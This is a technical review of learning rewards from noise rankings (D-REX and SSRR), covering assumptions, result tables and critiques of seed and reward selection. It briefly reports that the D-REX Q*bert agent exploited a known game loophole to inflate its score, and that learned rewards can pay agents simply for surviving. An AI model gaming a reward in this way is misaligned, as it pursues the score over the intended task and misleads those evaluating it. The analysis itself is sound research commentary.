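
This needs none of the assumptions behind the error count. States can depend on each other, several actions can be equally good, and the clone can be worse than random in some states as long as its advantage elsewhere outweighs this. For a robot, an average over the range of motor commands replaces the sum over actions. Checking the condition requires the true reward, which D-REX is meant to work without. The empirical evidence for monotonicity therefore comes from benchmarks with a known reward, where Brown and colleagues, and later Chen and colleagues, plotted return against noise.

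The requirement that later actions be noisy is easy to overlook, and it can defeat even a perfect clone. Suppose a robot can take a safe path, which always pays 4, or a ledge, which pays 10 if the robot makes five correct moves in a row and 0 if it falls. Each move on the ledge has four options, one of them correct. The clone always takes the ledge and never errs, which is optimal. At noise level ε, it still chooses the ledge with probability 1 − ε/2, and each move along it is correct with probability 1 − 0.75ε. Its average return is:

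| Noise level | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 10 | 3.60 | 1.72 | 1.60 | 2.00 |

More noise makes wrong actions more common at every step, yet purely random behaviour gets a higher return than the clone does at either ε = 0.5 or ε = 0.75. At ε = 0.75, choosing the ledge is worth only 0.16, because the robot will almost certainly fall off, while a random choice between ledge and path is worth 2.08. Replacing the clone's opening choice with a random one therefore gains 1.92. On the ledge, the clone's moves are still better than random ones, but the robot is rarely there for long, so replacing them loses only 0.86. The slope of the return is the sum of these two effects, +1.06, so the return rises with noise. With these five noise levels, D-REX would put two of the ten pairs of levels in the wrong order.

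A clone that beats random play, even by a wide margin, need not get steadily worse as noise increases, because that comparison covers only zero noise and full noise. In *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, Kakade and Langford (2002) studied the same kind of mixture for the opposite purpose, adding a little of a new policy to an old one to improve it. They pointed out that a small blend can raise the return even when switching completely to the new policy would lower it considerably. If the new policy is uniformly random, the blend is D-REX's noise, so a small amount of noise may improve a clone even if a large amount would make it much worse.

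D-REX compares noise levels some distance apart, so a small bump between two levels does no harm. A lemma from Kakade and Langford on the difference between two policies' returns leads to an exact condition for this case as well. For a lower level $\varepsilon_1$ and a higher level $\varepsilon_2$,

$$J(\varepsilon_1)-J(\varepsilon_2) = (\varepsilon_2-\varepsilon_1)\sum_s d_{\varepsilon_2}(s)\left[Q_{\varepsilon_1}\bigl(s,\pi_{\mathrm{BC}}(s)\bigr)-\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a Q_{\varepsilon_1}(s,a)\right]$$

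The states are now those that the noisier policy visits, and the values are for following the less noisy policy from there. So the ranking depends on whether the clone's actions are still better than random ones in the states that heavy noise leads to, which may be rare in the demonstrations.

### Averages and single rollouts

These conditions all concern $J$, the average return over every rollout a policy might produce. A D-REX label ranks one particular rollout above another, which is a stronger claim. The D-REX paper conflates the two when it states that the returns $J$ at successive noise levels are in the right order "with high-probability". Once the clone is trained, $J$ is a fixed number at each level, so the order is either right or wrong. The appendix instead shows that the number of wrong actions in a single rollout is highly likely to stay near its average, and only if states are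 independent.

Returns are much less regular than those error counts. On the ledge, the average return is 3.60 at ε = 0.25 and 1.72 at ε = 0.5, so the average returns match the order given by the labels. But the less noisy rollout scores higher in only 37% of all pairs with one rollout from each level. The two tie in 44% of pairs, usually because the robot fell both times, and the noisier rollout scores higher in 19%.

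Scores in real games vary a lot too. The Beam Rider clone that Brown and colleagues tested averaged 1,269 points with a standard deviation of 777. Suppose that some amount of noise cut the average by a fifth and left the spread unchanged. If scores were normally distributed, the noisier rollout would score higher about 41% of the time, or 28% of the time if the noise halved the average. Discarding pairs with similar noise levels, as the team did for the robots, helps here only if the average return falls appreciably across the gap in noise levels.

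Reward learning doesn't need every label to be right, because luck unrelated to the noise level tends to cancel over thousands of pairs. In the racing-game example, the first training step changed the weights in proportion to the average difference in feature counts between less noisy and noisier snippets. Suppose that the true reward is also a weighted sum of those features, and that training uses whole rollouts without discounting. Then the first step, on average, raises the learned reward's agreement with the true one (the inner product of their weights) exactly when the less noisy rollouts have the higher average return, even if many individual labels are wrong. Later steps give more weight to pairs that the network still predicts poorly, so this guarantee covers only the start of training.

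## How well did rewards learned from noise rankings perform?

Experimenters know a benchmark's true reward, so they can directly test what the theory leaves open. Brown and colleagues tested each stage of D-REX by measuring whether noise made the clones worse, whether the learned reward agreed with the true one, and whether policies trained on the learned reward beat the demonstrations. Those policies beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, but in several of the eight, a reward for merely staying alive could account for much of the improvement.

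### How the clones declined

The team plotted each clone's average true return at every noise level. Returns fell as the noise rose, until they matched random play. The team calls this decline near-monotonic, and the *D-REX Project Page* describes the Breakout and Beam Rider curves as roughly monotonic. Both descriptions are weaker than the monotonicity assumption, which requires returns to fall with every increase in noise.

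The plots are too coarse to settle the stricter claim. The Beam Rider clone's scores had a standard deviation of 777, so an average over 20 games has a standard error of about 174, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 246. A drop of 250 points from one noise level to the next, a fifth of the clone's score, would be hard to tell from chance. The robots had only five rollouts at each of 20 noise levels, and having more levels makes the steps between them smaller.

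With little noise, most clones did about as well as the average demonstration. HalfCheetah was the exception. Its demonstration scored 188, while its clone averaged −116. According to *Half Cheetah*, a documentation page for Gymnasium, a library of standard test environments, the reward is the robot's forward speed minus 0.1 times the sum of its squared motor commands. A robot that stands still therefore scores about 0. Six uniformly random commands reduce the reward by 0.2 per step on average, or 200 over an episode of 1,000 steps. If random motion gets the robot nowhere, it scores about −200. That is only 84 points below the clone's average, and the clone's scores had a standard deviation of 180. D-REX is supposed to start from a clone that is significantly better than random, and this clone barely met that condition.

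### Learned returns on better trajectories

To test the learned reward, the team summed it over the original demonstrations, the noisy rollouts, and new trajectories that the reward network had never seen. The new trajectories came from PPO agents trained on the true reward for longer than the demonstrator, so many were much better than anything in the training data. The plots for Hopper and HalfCheetah extend to true returns of 3,000, while the best demonstrations scored 1,168 and 188, respectively. The team describes the correlation between learned and true returns as relatively strong in most tasks, but gives no coefficients.

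This tests extrapolation, since a network that had only memorised the noisy rollouts would be unlikely to order better trajectories correctly. But it is an easier test than the policy training that follows in D-REX, because the new trajectories came from agents optimising the *true* reward. Training PPO on the learned reward pushes the policy towards behaviour that this reward overrates, which may not resemble any of the trajectories in the plots.

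For the robots, the network's inputs also made the reward somewhat easier to learn, because they included forward speed. It is one of the 17 numbers that describe HalfCheetah's state and one of the 11 that describe Hopper's. On HalfCheetah, a network that learned to use that one number would already capture most of the true reward.

To see what the Atari networks responded to, the team also covered one small patch of the screen at a time and recorded how much the predicted reward changed. They then picked out the screens with the highest and lowest predicted rewards from 15 held-out demonstrations. In Seaquest, the most convincing case, the network predicted the lowest reward for a screen one frame before a shark destroys the submarine and the highest for a screen with no threat nearby.

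Other games are harder to interpret. In Breakout the network scored a screen with many bricks gone above one with none gone, and in Space Invaders it gave its lowest score to the very start of a game. Those scores are sensible, but they also separate late screens from early ones. The network could have learned that regardless of the noise, from the rule that the better snippet in a pair starts no earlier than the worse one. In Q*bert the network attended to the stairs, and the team could not explain why.

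### The trained policies

The table below gives average true returns. For D-REX, the standard deviation over 20 rollouts is in brackets. GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) trains a policy to fool a classifier meant to distinguish its behavior from the demonstrator's. The last column is for an agent rewarded with +1 per time step, which the team tested only on the games.

| Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | Clone | GAIL | D-REX | +1 per step |
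|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,029 | 1,168 | 944 | 2,700 | 2,072 (1,574) | – |
| HalfCheetah | 188 | 188 | −116 | 85 | 973 (96) | – |
| Beam Rider | 1,524 | 2,216 | 1,269 | 1,778 | 7,220 (2,222) | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 34.5 | 59 | 29.8 | 0.3 | 94.7 (16.5) | 68.9 |
| Enduro | 85.5 | 134 | 83.4 | 62.4 | 247.9 (88.4) | 0 |
| Pong | 3.7 | 14 | 8.6 | −3.4 | −9.5 (9.8) | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 770 | 850 | 1,014 | 738 | 22,544 (7,434) | 17,074 |
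| Seaquest | 524 | 720 | 530 | 554 | 801 (4.4) | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 539 | 930 | 427 | 365 | 1,123 (501) | 624 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration on every task except Pong. Brown and colleagues reported improvements of 77% on Hopper, 418% on HalfCheetah and an average of 39% on the games, excluding Q*bert. Results on the games ranged from +226% in Beam Rider to −168% in Pong, where percentages mean little because scores can be negative. They excluded Q*bert because the agent had exploited a known loophole. This was probably the bug that *Back to Basics* (2018) describes, in which the game fails to advance after the first level and the score rises almost without limit.

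On Hopper, the same policy sometimes scored about three times as high as the average demonstration and sometimes clearly lower. Its returns had a mean of 2,072 and a standard deviation of 1,574. Because returns on this task are hardly ever negative, a spread that large means the best rollout scored about 3,200 or more. The worst must have scored below about 700, unless some rollout went far beyond 3,800, the reward threshold in Gymnasium's *Hopper*.

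Scores on Seaquest, by contrast, barely varied. Their mean was 801 and their standard deviation 4.4, which would fit 19 games of 800 points and one of 820. Perhaps the submarine never surfaced for air and so ran out at about the same moment every time. The team had masked the oxygen meter, so the reward network could not have learned to use it.

The team also compared worst cases, though only for the games. D-REX's worst game was better than the demonstrator's worst in six of the seven:

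| Game | Demonstrator's worst | D-REX's worst |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 900 | 2,916 |
| Breakout | 17 | 62 |
| Enduro | 37 | 152 |
| Pong | −5 | −21 |
| Q*bert | 575 | 7,675 |
| Seaquest | 320 | 800 |
| Space Invaders | 190 | 575 |

In five games, D-REX's worst score was higher than the best demonstration, so the high averages there don't come from a few lucky episodes. In Pong, −21 means the agent lost every point. There is no such table for the robots, and it would have been most useful for Hopper.

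Each of these results comes from the best of three PPO runs with different random seeds, judged by true return. If the average returns of training runs are normally distributed, the best of three is, on average, 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. The team doesn't report the other two runs, so the size of this advantage is unknown. It can't be estimated from the standard deviations in the table, which measure variation between rollouts of the chosen policy, not between training runs. The selection also affects the worst-case results, which are the worst games of the best run.

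Selecting the best run can hardly explain a tripled score in Beam Rider. It matters more in Space Invaders, where D-REX beat the best demonstration by 193 points and the standard error over 20 games is 112. Users can't make this selection, so they should expect a score closer to that of the average run.

The three seeds also covered only the last stage of the procedure. Chen and colleagues later found that results depended heavily on which noisy rollouts a seed produced, so they repeated their comparison on five sets of rollouts. The 2019 experiments did not measure this variation.

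### Paying for survival

The sigmoid made every D-REX reward in the games positive, which rewarded the agent for staying alive. The agent that received a constant reward of +1 shows how well rewarding survival works by itself.

The +1 agent achieved 75% of D-REX's gain over the best demonstration in Q*bert, 67% in Beam Rider and 28% in Breakout. In Space Invaders, it beat the average demonstration but not the best one, while D-REX beat both. Most of D-REX's gain in Beam Rider, the most impressive of the ordinary Atari results, can therefore be explained without the noise labels.

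Brown and colleagues take the +1 agent's failure in Enduro and Seaquest as evidence that D-REX learned more than a survival bonus. It probably did, given how the Seaquest network reacted to the shark, but the comparison isn't quite fair because only D-REX had the no-op recordings, from which it learned that idling is bad. A better baseline would have been a reward of +1 for every step on which the player isn't idling, which the team didn't test. In Enduro, where the score depends on overtaking other cars, simply driving might be enough for a respectable result.

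In Pong, the +1 agent did better than D-REX, but both did much worse than the clone. A reward for each step encourages long rallies, no matter who wins them. The learned reward network gave its lowest reward to a screen where the ball returns to play after the opponent has scored, which is a good sign, but it also responded to irrelevant marks outside the playing field. The clone played well by the demonstrator's standards, so a poor clone can't explain these results.

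Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, had already described this problem in GAIL and related imitation methods, which commonly use a reward that is never negative. The policy then earns reward for prolonging the episode, however well or badly the classifier judges its actions. Good performance is therefore weak evidence that the learned reward is good.

They also showed that the same bonus does harm when a task should end quickly. In their example, the demonstrator goes from a first state to a second and then to the goal. The learned reward is 0.3 for the first move, 0.477 for the last and almost nothing for going back to the first state. With a discount factor of 0.99, the demonstrator's route earns 0.77. A policy that goes back once before finishing earns 1.06, so training favors the slower route.

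Testing a method both on tasks where survival is good and on tasks where it is bad can expose such a bias. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic environments, includes two tasks that are identical except that every step earns +1 in one and −1 in the other. A method that always prolongs the episode does well on the first and badly on the second. None of the nine D-REX tasks rewards an early finish, so a bias towards survival would not have shown up as a low score in the 2019 results.

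HalfCheetah avoids this problem because its episodes always last 1,000 steps. No policy can get more reward by surviving longer, and a constant reward would give PPO nothing to learn from. D-REX still raised the return from 188 to 973, with little variation between rollouts, while GAIL and the clone both fell short of the demonstration. Chen and colleagues also improved on a demonstration with D-REX on this robot, raising the return from 1,085 to 1,619. The 2019 HalfCheetah result is the best evidence from that year that a reward learned from noise rankings can produce a policy that outperforms the demonstrator. Surprisingly, it comes from the task with the worst clone, though the demonstrator barely moved forward, which also left a lot of room for improvement.

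### Hopper without early endings

The survival explanation is much more plausible for Hopper. For each step it stays upright, the robot earns 1 point plus its forward speed, minus a very small penalty for its motor commands. If a robot earns 3 points per step and falls after 350 steps, the episode ends with a return of 1,050. If it kept the same gait for all 1,000 steps, it would score 3,000 without hopping any faster.

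The 2019 Hopper demonstrator probably fell early. Brown and colleagues describe the demonstration as one trajectory of 1,000 steps, but the table lists different values for the average and best demonstration, which a single episode could not have. The 1,000 steps probably contain several shorter episodes, in which case staying upright longer could explain most of D-REX's gain. If they were a single episode, the robot stayed upright throughout, nearly all of its return was the bonus for doing so, and D-REX's improvement must have come from speed.

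GAIL's results support the same conclusion. GAIL averaged 2,700 on Hopper, more than D-REX and more than twice the best demonstration, although it aims only to match the demonstrator and gets no information about which behaviour is better. On HalfCheetah, where the agent earns no reward for surviving, it scored 85, below the demonstration. A survival bonus of the kind that Kostrikov and colleagues describe would produce this pattern. Because GAIL more than doubled the demonstrator's return on Hopper without any ranking, D-REX's smaller gain there is weak evidence about the value of noise labels.

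The survival explanation also makes the agreement between learned and true returns on this robot weaker evidence that the reward was learned well. Because a fall ends the episode, even a constant reward correlates almost perfectly with the true return. Rescaling the learned returns to the range of the true ones, as the 2019 team did, would also make the two look the same in a plot.

Chen and colleagues turned off early endings for Hopper and Ant, then measured the *reward correlation*, which is the correlation between learned and true returns over a set of trajectories. For D-REX with rollouts from a cloned policy, it averaged −0.023 on Hopper over five sets of rollouts, with a standard deviation of 0.129, so the learned reward was useless for telling good hopping from bad. The correlation was 0.621 on Ant and 0.845 on HalfCheetah, which needed no such change.

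The experiment doesn't show that the 2019 Hopper reward was only a survival bonus. Chen and colleagues did not run the same comparison with early endings on, so it is impossible to say how much of the failure came from turning them off. They also used four demonstrations, which came from a different learning algorithm.

Removing early endings also makes the clone's task harder. Rollouts that end early consist almost entirely of hopping, but without early endings, a clone that falls after 100 steps spends the other 900 on the ground, where it has no examples to follow. If it falls early at most noise levels, most snippets show a robot on the floor, and the labels mostly rank fallen robots against each other. The other results fit this account. Chen and colleagues' own method did no better with the same cloned rollouts (−0.050), while D-REX reached 0.797 when the rollouts came from a policy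 trained by AIRL instead, so noise labels could produce a useful Hopper reward, but apparently not with that clone.

The 2019 robots may also not have received a constant bonus. Brown and colleagues didn't use the sigmoid for them, so the learned reward could be negative. According to Chen and colleagues, the ranked snippets were equally long. Adding a constant to the reward doesn't change the ranking loss for such pairs, so the labels don't favour a positive reward. Brown and colleagues also normalised the robots' rewards with a running mean and standard deviation before passing them to PPO. If this step subtracted the mean, it would have removed most of any constant bonus.

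Training an agent on +1 per step, as the team did on the games, could settle whether the noise labels explain D-REX's score on the 2019 version of Hopper. If that agent reached about 2,000, the score could not be credited to the labels.

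## Can the size of the drop in performance be learned as well as its order?

D-REX ranks a rollout at ε = 0.25 above one at ε = 0.5, but does not specify how much better it is. Chen and colleagues objected that the pairwise loss then sets the size of the difference arbitrarily. Their method, self-supervised reward regression (SSRR), estimates the size of each drop in performance and trains the reward network to reproduce it.

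### The halfway rule

Suppose three rollouts from three rising noise levels have learned returns $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$. Chen and colleagues proved that, with $r_1$ and $r_3$ fixed, the pairwise loss is lowest when $r_2$ is exactly halfway between them.

The proof is short. Write $R_i$ for $e^{r_i}$. The comparison between the two outer rollouts doesn't involve $r_2$, so only two pairs matter. The loss is lowest when the product of their predicted probabilities is highest:

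$$\frac{R_1}{R_1+R_2}\cdot\frac{R_2}{R_2+R_3}=\frac{R_1}{R_1+R_3+R_2+\dfrac{R_1R_3}{R_2}}$$

Only the last two terms of the denominator depend on $R_2$. Their product is always $R_1R_3$, and two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. So $R_2=\sqrt{R_1R_3}$, and taking logarithms gives

$$r_2=\frac{r_1+r_3}{2}$$

This argument doesn't use the noise levels, so if the outer rollouts come from ε = 0 and ε = 1, the loss is lowest at the same middle return whether the middle rollout had 1% noise or 50%. Suppose that the outer returns are 4 and 0 and that 1% noise does almost no harm, so that the accurate middle return is 3.8. The loss on the two pairs is 0.62 at 3.8 and 0.25 at the midpoint, 2, so training would move the middle return away from its accurate value.

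With more levels, the loss is still lowest when the steps from one level to the next are nearly equal, however unequal the real drops are. For four levels with outer returns of 9 and 0 and all six pairs in the loss, the best middle returns are 6.02 and 2.98.

### What the rule means for a trained network

The proof lets the middle return take any value, but a real reward network is more constrained. It computes a return from a snippet's contents, so it can separate two noise levels only as far as their snippets differ. At ε = 0.01, about 60% of 50-step snippets contain no random action. Those snippets look just like ones from ε = 0, so no network could place their returns halfway between those of ε = 0 and random behaviour.

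When snippets from two noise levels are hard to tell apart, the loss is lowest when the gap between their predicted returns reflects how often the network can distinguish them. For example, if the network can pick out the less noisy snippet only 60% of the time, the best predicted probability is 0.6, which corresponds to a difference in return of $\ln(0.6/0.4)\approx0.41$. The learned gap between two noise levels therefore depends on how recognisable the noise is, which is not the same as how much it lowers performance.

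The 1% example also wouldn't arise in the D-REX robot experiments, because Brown and colleagues discarded pairs of rollouts whose noise levels differed by less than 0.3. Without the comparison between 0% and 1%, no term in the loss pulls the middle return down to the midpoint. *Robot Learning from Heterogeneous Demonstration* (Chen, 2020), the master's thesis where SSRR first appeared, mentions the 0.3 margin but states the theorem for all three pairs.

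The objection does survive in a weaker form. Several features of behaviour may get steadily worse with noise, and the order of the noise levels can't show which of them the task rewards. Suppose that a racing game rewards only overtaking, and that snippets of the clone's driving contain the following:

| Count per snippet | ε = 0 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars overtaken | 8 | 1 | 0 |
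| Jerks of the steering wheel | 0 | 5 | 10 |

A reward for overtaking and a penalty for jerks both put the three levels in the right order. If each is scaled so that the outer returns are 4 and 0, the middle return is 0.5 under the overtaking reward and 2 under the jerk penalty. The total loss over the two neighbouring pairs is then 0.50 for the overtaking reward and 0.25 for the jerk penalty. At this scale, pairwise training favours the jerk penalty only because jerks increase in equal steps. If training also used the fact that most of the performance is lost by ε = 0.5, the overtaking reward would be the better explanation.

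### Measured noise–performance curves

Chen and colleagues injected noise into policies from three kinds of trained agent on a range of Atari and MuJoCo tasks, and plotted the true returns to see how performance falls. The curves differed between tasks, and between agents on the same task. Many were shaped like a falling sigmoid, with a flat stretch, a steep drop and another flat stretch.

A sigmoid with four adjustable parameters fitted these curves with an average R² of 0.996, where an R² of 1 means that the curve accounts for all the variation. Under D-REX's implicit assumption, which for evenly spaced noise levels is roughly a straight line, the figure was 0.812. (Cui, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Aux-AIRL*, quote the same two numbers as correlations between learned and true rewards, but they describe the fit of the curves.)

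There is good evidence that performance often falls unevenly. A sigmoid has an advantage over a straight line because it is more flexible, and a very gradual sigmoid is almost straight. But the sigmoid's R² of 0.996 is high, and the straight lines' average of 0.812 leaves room for some that fit badly.

Chen and colleagues injected the noise into fully trained policies, whose performance can fall a long way, so their result is weaker evidence about the policies that D-REX and SSRR have to work with. A policy cloned from a poor demonstrator may perform badly even before noise is added. In the 2019 experiments, the HalfCheetah clone scored little better than would be expected from random motion, so almost any shape would fit its curve about equally well. Brown and colleagues plotted the decline of clones of mediocre demonstrators, but they didn't fit curves to it.

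### A curve in place of a ranking

The sigmoid in SSRR is

$$\sigma(\varepsilon)=\frac{c}{1+\exp\bigl(-k(\varepsilon-x_0)\bigr)}+y_0$$

When performance falls with noise, $c$ is the total size of the drop, $y_0$ is the floor, and $x_0$ is the noise level at which half the drop has occurred. The steepness, $k$, is negative.

Take $c=1000$, $k=-10$, $x_0=0.3$ and $y_0=0$. At ε = 0.5, the exponent is $10\times0.2=2$, so the curve's value is $1000/(1+e^2)\approx119$. The table compares the sigmoid with a straight line between the same endpoints:

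| Noise level | 0 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 953 | 948 | 622 | 119 | 11 | 1 |
| Straight line | 953 | 943 | 715 | 477 | 239 | 1 |

With three rollouts at ε = 0, 0.5 and 1, the halfway rule would give the middle one a value of 477, four times its value on the sigmoid. If the middle rollout were at ε = 0.01 instead, the rule would still give it 477, about half its sigmoid value of 948.

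The sigmoid is most useful where the curve is flat. Between ε = 0.75 and ε = 1 the return drops by only 10 points, so which of two rollouts does better is mostly chance. D-REX still labels every such pair, and those labels count as much as the ones for ε = 0 and ε = 0.25, where the drop is 330 points. SSRR gives the two high noise levels almost the same target, so the network isn't trained to exaggerate the difference between them.

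A sigmoid can only rise or only fall, so SSRR still relies on performance moving in one direction as noise increases. It cannot represent a policy that gets worse under moderate noise and then recovers, as the robot on the ledge did. Cui and colleagues tested whether the method needs a sigmoid in particular.

### From demonstrations to targets

Drawing the curve requires a score for each noisy rollout, and the true reward isn't available. SSRR gets its scores from AIRL, which learns a policy and a reward function together. For every state and action, AIRL's classifier estimates the probability that the action came from the demonstrator:

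$$D(s,a)=\frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)}+\pi(a\mid s)}$$

Here $f$ is the learned reward and $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the current policy chooses action $a$ in state $s$. Suppose the policy chooses an action 20% of the time and $e^f$ is also 0.2, so that $D=0.5$. If the demonstrator chooses that action more than 20% of the time in the same state, classifier training raises $f$, and the policy then learns to choose the action more often too. Training produces an initial policy to degrade with noise and an initial reward to score the results, whereas behavioral cloning provides only the policy.

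SSRR uses the initial reward from AIRL only to measure how far noisy behaviour falls below the demonstrator's. The reward doesn't have to identify anything better than the demonstrations, so AIRL seems an adequate source for it, even though AIRL treats the demonstrations as the standard to reach and SSRR is meant to surpass them.

SSRR has three phases. *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2021), a follow-up paper, describes them. In the first phase, SSRR trains AIRL on the demonstrations and runs the resulting policy at 21 noise levels, evenly spaced from 0 to 1, adding noise the same way as D-REX. It stores each rollout's noise level, states and actions, and the initial reward at every step.

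The second phase adds up the initial rewards along each rollout and fits the sigmoid to the totals by least squares. The 2021 paper compares the sigmoid to a low-pass filter because it smooths out erratic jumps in the output of AIRL's neural network. The sigmoid has four parameters and is fitted to rollouts at 21 noise levels, so one badly scored rollout has little influence. Smoothing can't correct an error that affects a whole range of noise levels. If the initial reward is too high for everything above ε = 0.5, for example because its training data included no robot on its back, the fitted curve will be too high there as well.

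In the third phase, a new reward network $R_\theta$ learns to give each rollout a return that matches the curve:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\sum_t R_\theta(s_t,a_t)-\sigma(\varepsilon)\right)^2\right]$$

Like D-REX, SSRR trains on snippets, and it scales each target in proportion to the snippet's length. In the example above, a 50-step snippet from a 1,000-step rollout would have a target of 47.6 at ε = 0, 6.0 at ε = 0.5 and 0.05 at ε = 1. This scaling treats the return as if it built up evenly during the rollout, which is reasonable for a robot running at a steady speed but much less reasonable for a task whose reward comes at the end.

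All rollouts from one noise level have the same target, even if the initial reward scored some much higher than others. The initial reward therefore influences the new one only through the four parameters of the curve, and the new network has to work out which features of behaviour explain the drop. In the racing game, with whole-rollout targets of 953, 119 and 1 applied to the three columns of counts, a reward of 119 per car overtaken gives 952, 119 and 0, which is almost a perfect fit. The best reward based on jerks, even with a constant added, misses the three targets by 119, 239 and 119. Regression on the curve thus picks out overtaking, where the pairwise loss favoured smooth steering. (The squared error also fixes the scale and zero point of the reward, which a ranking leaves open.)

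SSRR then trains the final policy on $R_\theta$ with reinforcement learning. AIRL also uses reinforcement learning, so SSRR needs two long rounds of practice in the environment, while D-REX needs only one.

### Noisy-AIRL

Ordinary AIRL trains its classifier on the demonstrations and the policy's behaviour, without added noise. SSRR then uses the classifier's reward to score rollouts full of random actions, many of which lead to states that neither the demonstrator nor the policy visited. In the thesis, SSRR failed on Hopper when Chen stopped episodes from ending early. He attributed the failure to an initial reward too poor to give an accurate sigmoid.

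His first remedy was optimality-parameterized AIRL (OP-AIRL), which tells the classifier how noisy each example is:

$$D(s,a)=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,e^{f(s,a)}}{(1-\varepsilon)\,e^{f(s,a)}+\pi(a\mid s)}$$

At ε = 0 this is ordinary AIRL. At ε = 1 the reward term disappears, so purely random behaviour has no effect on $f$. The factor $1-\varepsilon$ acts as a kind of confidence weight. OP-AIRL needs noisy demonstrations as well as noisy practice, so Chen cloned the demonstrator and injected noise into the clone, as D-REX does.

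The published method uses Noisy-AIRL instead. It injects noise into the policy's rollouts *while* the classifier is learning, so that the initial reward gets practice on the kinds of states it will later have to score. This creates a mismatch, because AIRL's formula assumes that the non-demonstrator actions come from $\pi$, and many of them are now random. Noisy-AIRL corrects for this by multiplying each noisy example's contribution to the classifier's loss by an importance weight:

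$$w(s,a)=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_\varepsilon(a\mid s)},\qquad \pi_\varepsilon(a\mid s)=\varepsilon\,U(a)+(1-\varepsilon)\,\pi(a\mid s)$$

where $U(a)$ is the probability of the action under uniformly random choice. For continuous motor commands, probability densities take the place of probabilities.

Suppose there are four possible moves, and the policy chooses its favourite with probability 0.94 and each of the others with probability 0.02. At ε = 0.5, the noisy policy chooses the favourite with probability 0.595 and each of the others with probability 0.135. The favourite's weight is $0.94/0.595\approx1.58$, and the weight of each other move is $0.02/0.135\approx0.15$. After weighting, the favourite accounts for 94% of the total, as it would without noise.

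The weight restores the proportions of actions within each state without changing the mix of states. The method needs this so that the classifier trains on the unfamiliar states that noise leads to, but mostly on the actions the policy itself would take there. The weights can't exceed $1/(1-\varepsilon)$, which is 2 in this example, so they stay moderate at most noise levels. At high noise levels this limit rises steeply, and a few examples could dominate the loss.

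### How accurate were the rewards?

Chen and colleagues measured reward correlations on HalfCheetah, Ant and Hopper, with five repetitions of each method. These are the averages on the first two robots:

| Robot | D-REX with cloned rollouts | SSRR with AIRL | SSRR with Noisy-AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.845 | 0.917 | 0.941 |
| Ant | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.970 |

On Ant, SSRR was no better than D-REX when it used ordinary AIRL, and beat it only with Noisy-AIRL. Estimating the size of the drop apparently doesn't help if the initial reward can't score noisy behaviour properly.

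Chen and colleagues summarise their results as a correlation of about 0.95 for SSRR against about 0.75 for earlier work. The 0.75 matches the average of D-REX's correlations on three robots, 0.845, 0.621 and 0.797, but the last of these, for Hopper, used rollouts from an AIRL policy. With the cloned rollouts that D-REX normally uses, the Hopper correlation was −0.023, which would lower the average to 0.48. The 0.75 therefore overstates D-REX's results as a complete method. The comparison with SSRR also combines two changes, a new loss and a new source of rollouts, which need separate tests.

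The thesis separates them. Chen generated sets of noisy HalfCheetah rollouts and trained both D-REX and SSRR on each set, starting from a single demonstration that scored 188:

| Source of the rollouts | D-REX | SSRR |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy | 0.895 | 0.917 |
| AIRL | 0.818 | 0.933 |
| OP-AIRL | 0.709 | 0.948 |

Each number is the average of five sets. For the cloned policy, the thesis reports averages of 0.900 and 0.929, which don't match the individual results it lists. On cloned rollouts, SSRR's small advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.147), so the 2019 method would have gained little from the new loss alone. On AIRL rollouts, the difference was much larger and significant (p = 0.0005).

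Chen's explanation is that AIRL's reward is more accurate for the policy it was trained with than for a cloned policy. That may be right, but most of the difference comes from D-REX, which fell by 0.077 when Chen switched from cloned to AIRL rollouts, while SSRR improved by only 0.016. The AIRL policy's performance may fall less evenly with noise than the clone's, which would fit the halfway objection, but the thesis doesn't compare the two curves.

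The difference was largest on Hopper without early endings. When both methods learned from OP-AIRL's rollouts, SSRR's correlation averaged 0.906 and D-REX's 0.024. D-REX did reach 0.797 on this robot in the later paper, with different demonstrations and a different generator, so ranking can work there. D-REX's results seem to depend far more on where the rollouts come from.

### Better policies, selected by the true reward

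The policies trained on SSRR's rewards clearly outscored those trained on D-REX's:

| Robot | D-REX | SSRR | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,619 | 2,853 | +76% |
| Hopper | 1,574 | 3,298 | +110% |
| Ant | 2,185 | 3,944 | +81% |

SSRR's score on HalfCheetah is 163% higher than the demonstrations' 1,085, and on Ant its gain over the demonstrations was 241%. (The paper's list of contributions gives 141% for Ant, which doesn't agree with its own results table.)

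The SSRR score for each robot comes from one of five learned reward functions. Chen and colleagues chose the one that correlated best with the true returns and trained a policy on it. Cui and colleagues object that this is impractical, since nobody has the true reward for a real task. Someone using SSRR would have to pick one of the five without knowing which is best, or try them all on the robot.

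The selection made little difference to the correlations themselves. On Ant, the five had a standard deviation of only 0.006, so the best can't have been much better than the average. The trouble is that a small difference in correlation says little about the policy that will result. Cui and colleagues ran SSRR three times on HalfCheetah, with the following results:

| Run | Reward correlation | Policy's true return |
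|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.971 | 1,727 |
| 2 | 0.955 | 2,419 |
| 3 | 0.969 | −699 |

The reward with the lowest correlation produced the best policy, while a reward with a correlation of 0.969 produced a policy that ran backwards or thrashed. Standing still scores about 0 on this robot. The three runs averaged 1,149, barely above the demonstrations. On Hopper the average was 1,917, well above the demonstrations but far below the published 3,298. Cui and colleagues attribute the instability to AIRL at the start of the procedure and reinforcement learning at the end.

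Choosing by correlation would not have picked the best of these three runs, so the selection may have inflated the published scores less than it first appears. The larger weakness is that a result from one reward function does not show this spread. In the 2021 follow-up, a high correlation also did not lead to a good policy for one variant, which produced bad trajectories in a different way. Its average correlation on Ant was 0.941, but the policy trained on its best reward scored 956, below the demonstrations' average of 1,298.

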